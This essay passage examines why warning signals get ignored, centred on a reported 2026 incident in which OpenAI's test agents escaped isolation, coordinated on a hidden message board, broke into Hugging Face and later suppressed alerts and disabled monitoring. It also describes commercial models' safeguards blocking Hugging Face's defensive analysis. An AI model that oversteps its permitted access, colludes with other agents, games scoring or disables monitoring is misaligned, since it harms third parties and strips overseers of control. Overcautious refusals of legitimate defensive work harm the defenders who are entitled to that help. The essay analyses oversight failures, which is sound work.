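A notice can also make people more cautious without improving their judgment. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson had 400 people answer difficult questions with advice from a language model. They tried three ways of discouraging blind trust, including a disclaimer. These reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally failed to help people both rely on the model when it was right and ignore it when it was wrong.

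### Designs that get a response

The simplest way to reduce alarm fatigue is to remove alarms that nobody needs to act on. A heart unit at Boston Medical Center cut its audible alarms by 89 percent without extra staff or equipment (Whalen et al., 2014). Most of the noise had come from minor alarms that stopped by themselves. The unit changed the limits that set them off and turned some into crisis alarms that a nurse had to check and deal with every time, so each remaining alarm called for a response.

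Automatic stops work even if nobody is paying attention. When Anthropic's check blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually tries a safer approach. The system involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and if no user is available, it ends the session. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, the check would wrongly block three given harmless actions in a row about once in 16 million times if its errors were independent. They aren't, because an agent that retries the same harmless action may be blocked each time.

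Most false alarms therefore make the agent try once more without affecting the user. This approach would work less well in a hospital or a power station, where stopping can itself do harm.

People also need clear instructions on who must do what. Teams of AI agents checked their work more when researchers made one agent responsible for safety, and OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that human teams need something similar.

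### Eight weeks of signals at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access during the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, but they found ways around both restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test was scored.

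Some agents recognized that the attack was wrong and didn't take part. That was better than joining in, but an agent that quietly declines doesn't warn anyone.

METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and response from the investigation, so the main source on what people at OpenAI noticed is the company's own technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
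| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident were still unaware of the board |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged unusual network activity | Staff traced it to agents taking the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | An alert followed the crash of a software service that the agents had overloaded | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, then repaired it, and testing resumed on July 7 |
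| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in by unidentified AI agents | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked its agents to the break-in on July 20 |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company uses language models to pick out real threats from a large number of security signals, and this system flagged the attack. The agents broke in on July 11, and Hugging Face cut them off on July 13.

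Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the requests. The company then switched to an open model on its own computers and used it to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days.

OpenAI took about eight weeks from the first sighting to connect its agents with an attack on another company. Its current monitor might have raised the alarm sooner, but better detection alone might not have been enough, because staff let the test continue after the June 27 alert, two weeks before the break-in.

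The signal may have been harder to interpret because the test itself involved hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue, and only later as a result of misaligned behavior. Learning that suspicious activity comes from the company's own hacking test is reassuring to someone looking for an outside attacker, but should alarm someone looking for misaligned agents.

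Stopping the June test might have given staff time to find out how far the problem went, but it wouldn't necessarily have prevented the break-in, because agents in later tests carried it out using a different weakness. OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have led to an earlier response, and Jackson and Ford (2026) argue in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that the company missed several chances.

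OpenAI executives may have missed another warning. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

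### What changed after the break-in

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the break-in a "warning shot" for the company and the world. OpenAI saw it as evidence that highly capable agents without proper safeguards can now get around technical controls, cooperate through unapproved channels, and take dangerous actions that no person directed.

OpenAI locked away the main model involved and paused reward-based training of the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It also began requiring chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reward-based training or testing.

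Another new rule addresses the mistake of June 27. When a severe alert goes off, the staff on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default in June, when staff needed a reason to stop the test.

The rule will sometimes interrupt harmless work, and if most severe alerts are false, staff may get used to dismissing them. In August, the rule was still too new to have a track record. OpenAI wants severe alerts to eventually shut down the activity without waiting for a person.

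Governments also responded. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to a Pennsylvania Attorney General announcement. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He considers the attack "entirely foreseeable," according to a summary by Huo (2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

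OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. It pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards as evidence that it takes misalignment seriously.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. If that is right, OpenAI noticed these failures but did not tell the public about roughly two-thirds of them. California is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices and $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

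### Do warning shots work?

In debates about AI risk, a *warning shot* is a visible failure that does limited damage and could lead people to prevent a worse one. The law that followed the New London explosion is a grim precedent for the hope that people will respond this way. The Hugging Face break-in did far less damage and still led to a pause in training, new rules and a lawsuit.

The incident also gave people a concrete case to learn from. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers saw it as the first real example of a loss of control that researchers had long worried about. The Decoder reports that METR responded by calling for AI companies to log such incidents systematically, and for independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones or at least review the findings.

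The opposing view is that people can always find a reason not to act. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the Titan, a submersible that took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic. Its operator, OceanGate, answered doubts about the carbon-fiber hull by pointing to sensors meant to detect weakening. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors then recorded a permanent change in the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. The Titan made several more dives before it imploded in June 2023, killing all five people on board.

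The website argues that OceanGate lacked a good enough theory of such hulls to know which readings were dangerous, and that AI developers are in the same position. But ignorance explains only part of what happened to the Titan. In 2018 OceanGate's director of marine operations said the design was unsafe and refused to authorize crewed tests until someone scanned the hull for flaws. He knew what to do about the danger but couldn't make the company do it, and the company fired him.

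People can also take a warning less seriously because nothing terrible follows it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance* in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had found damage to its booster rocket seals after earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. OpenAI's reply that every major AI company faces the same problem may be true, but it could have a similar effect if people conclude that such incidents are normal.

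Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI treated the hack as a mostly ordinary technical problem. In September, a month after describing its training pause, the company released GPT-6 Astra even though the model was harder to monitor.

We can't tell from these examples how often warnings work, because people remember disasters better than the dives or tests that somebody called off in time. The events at OpenAI are more informative. The sighting in May, the alert in June and the crash in July led at most to repairs. The pause in training and the 30-minute rule came only after agents had attacked another company and the public knew about it. Publicity may not have been the only reason, since the break-in was also more serious than the earlier incidents. Still, the timing suggests that companies are more likely to act on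 a failure that outsiders can see.

Even a strict rule about alerts works only if the alerts reach someone. According to Bonta's complaint, as Boone reports, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.
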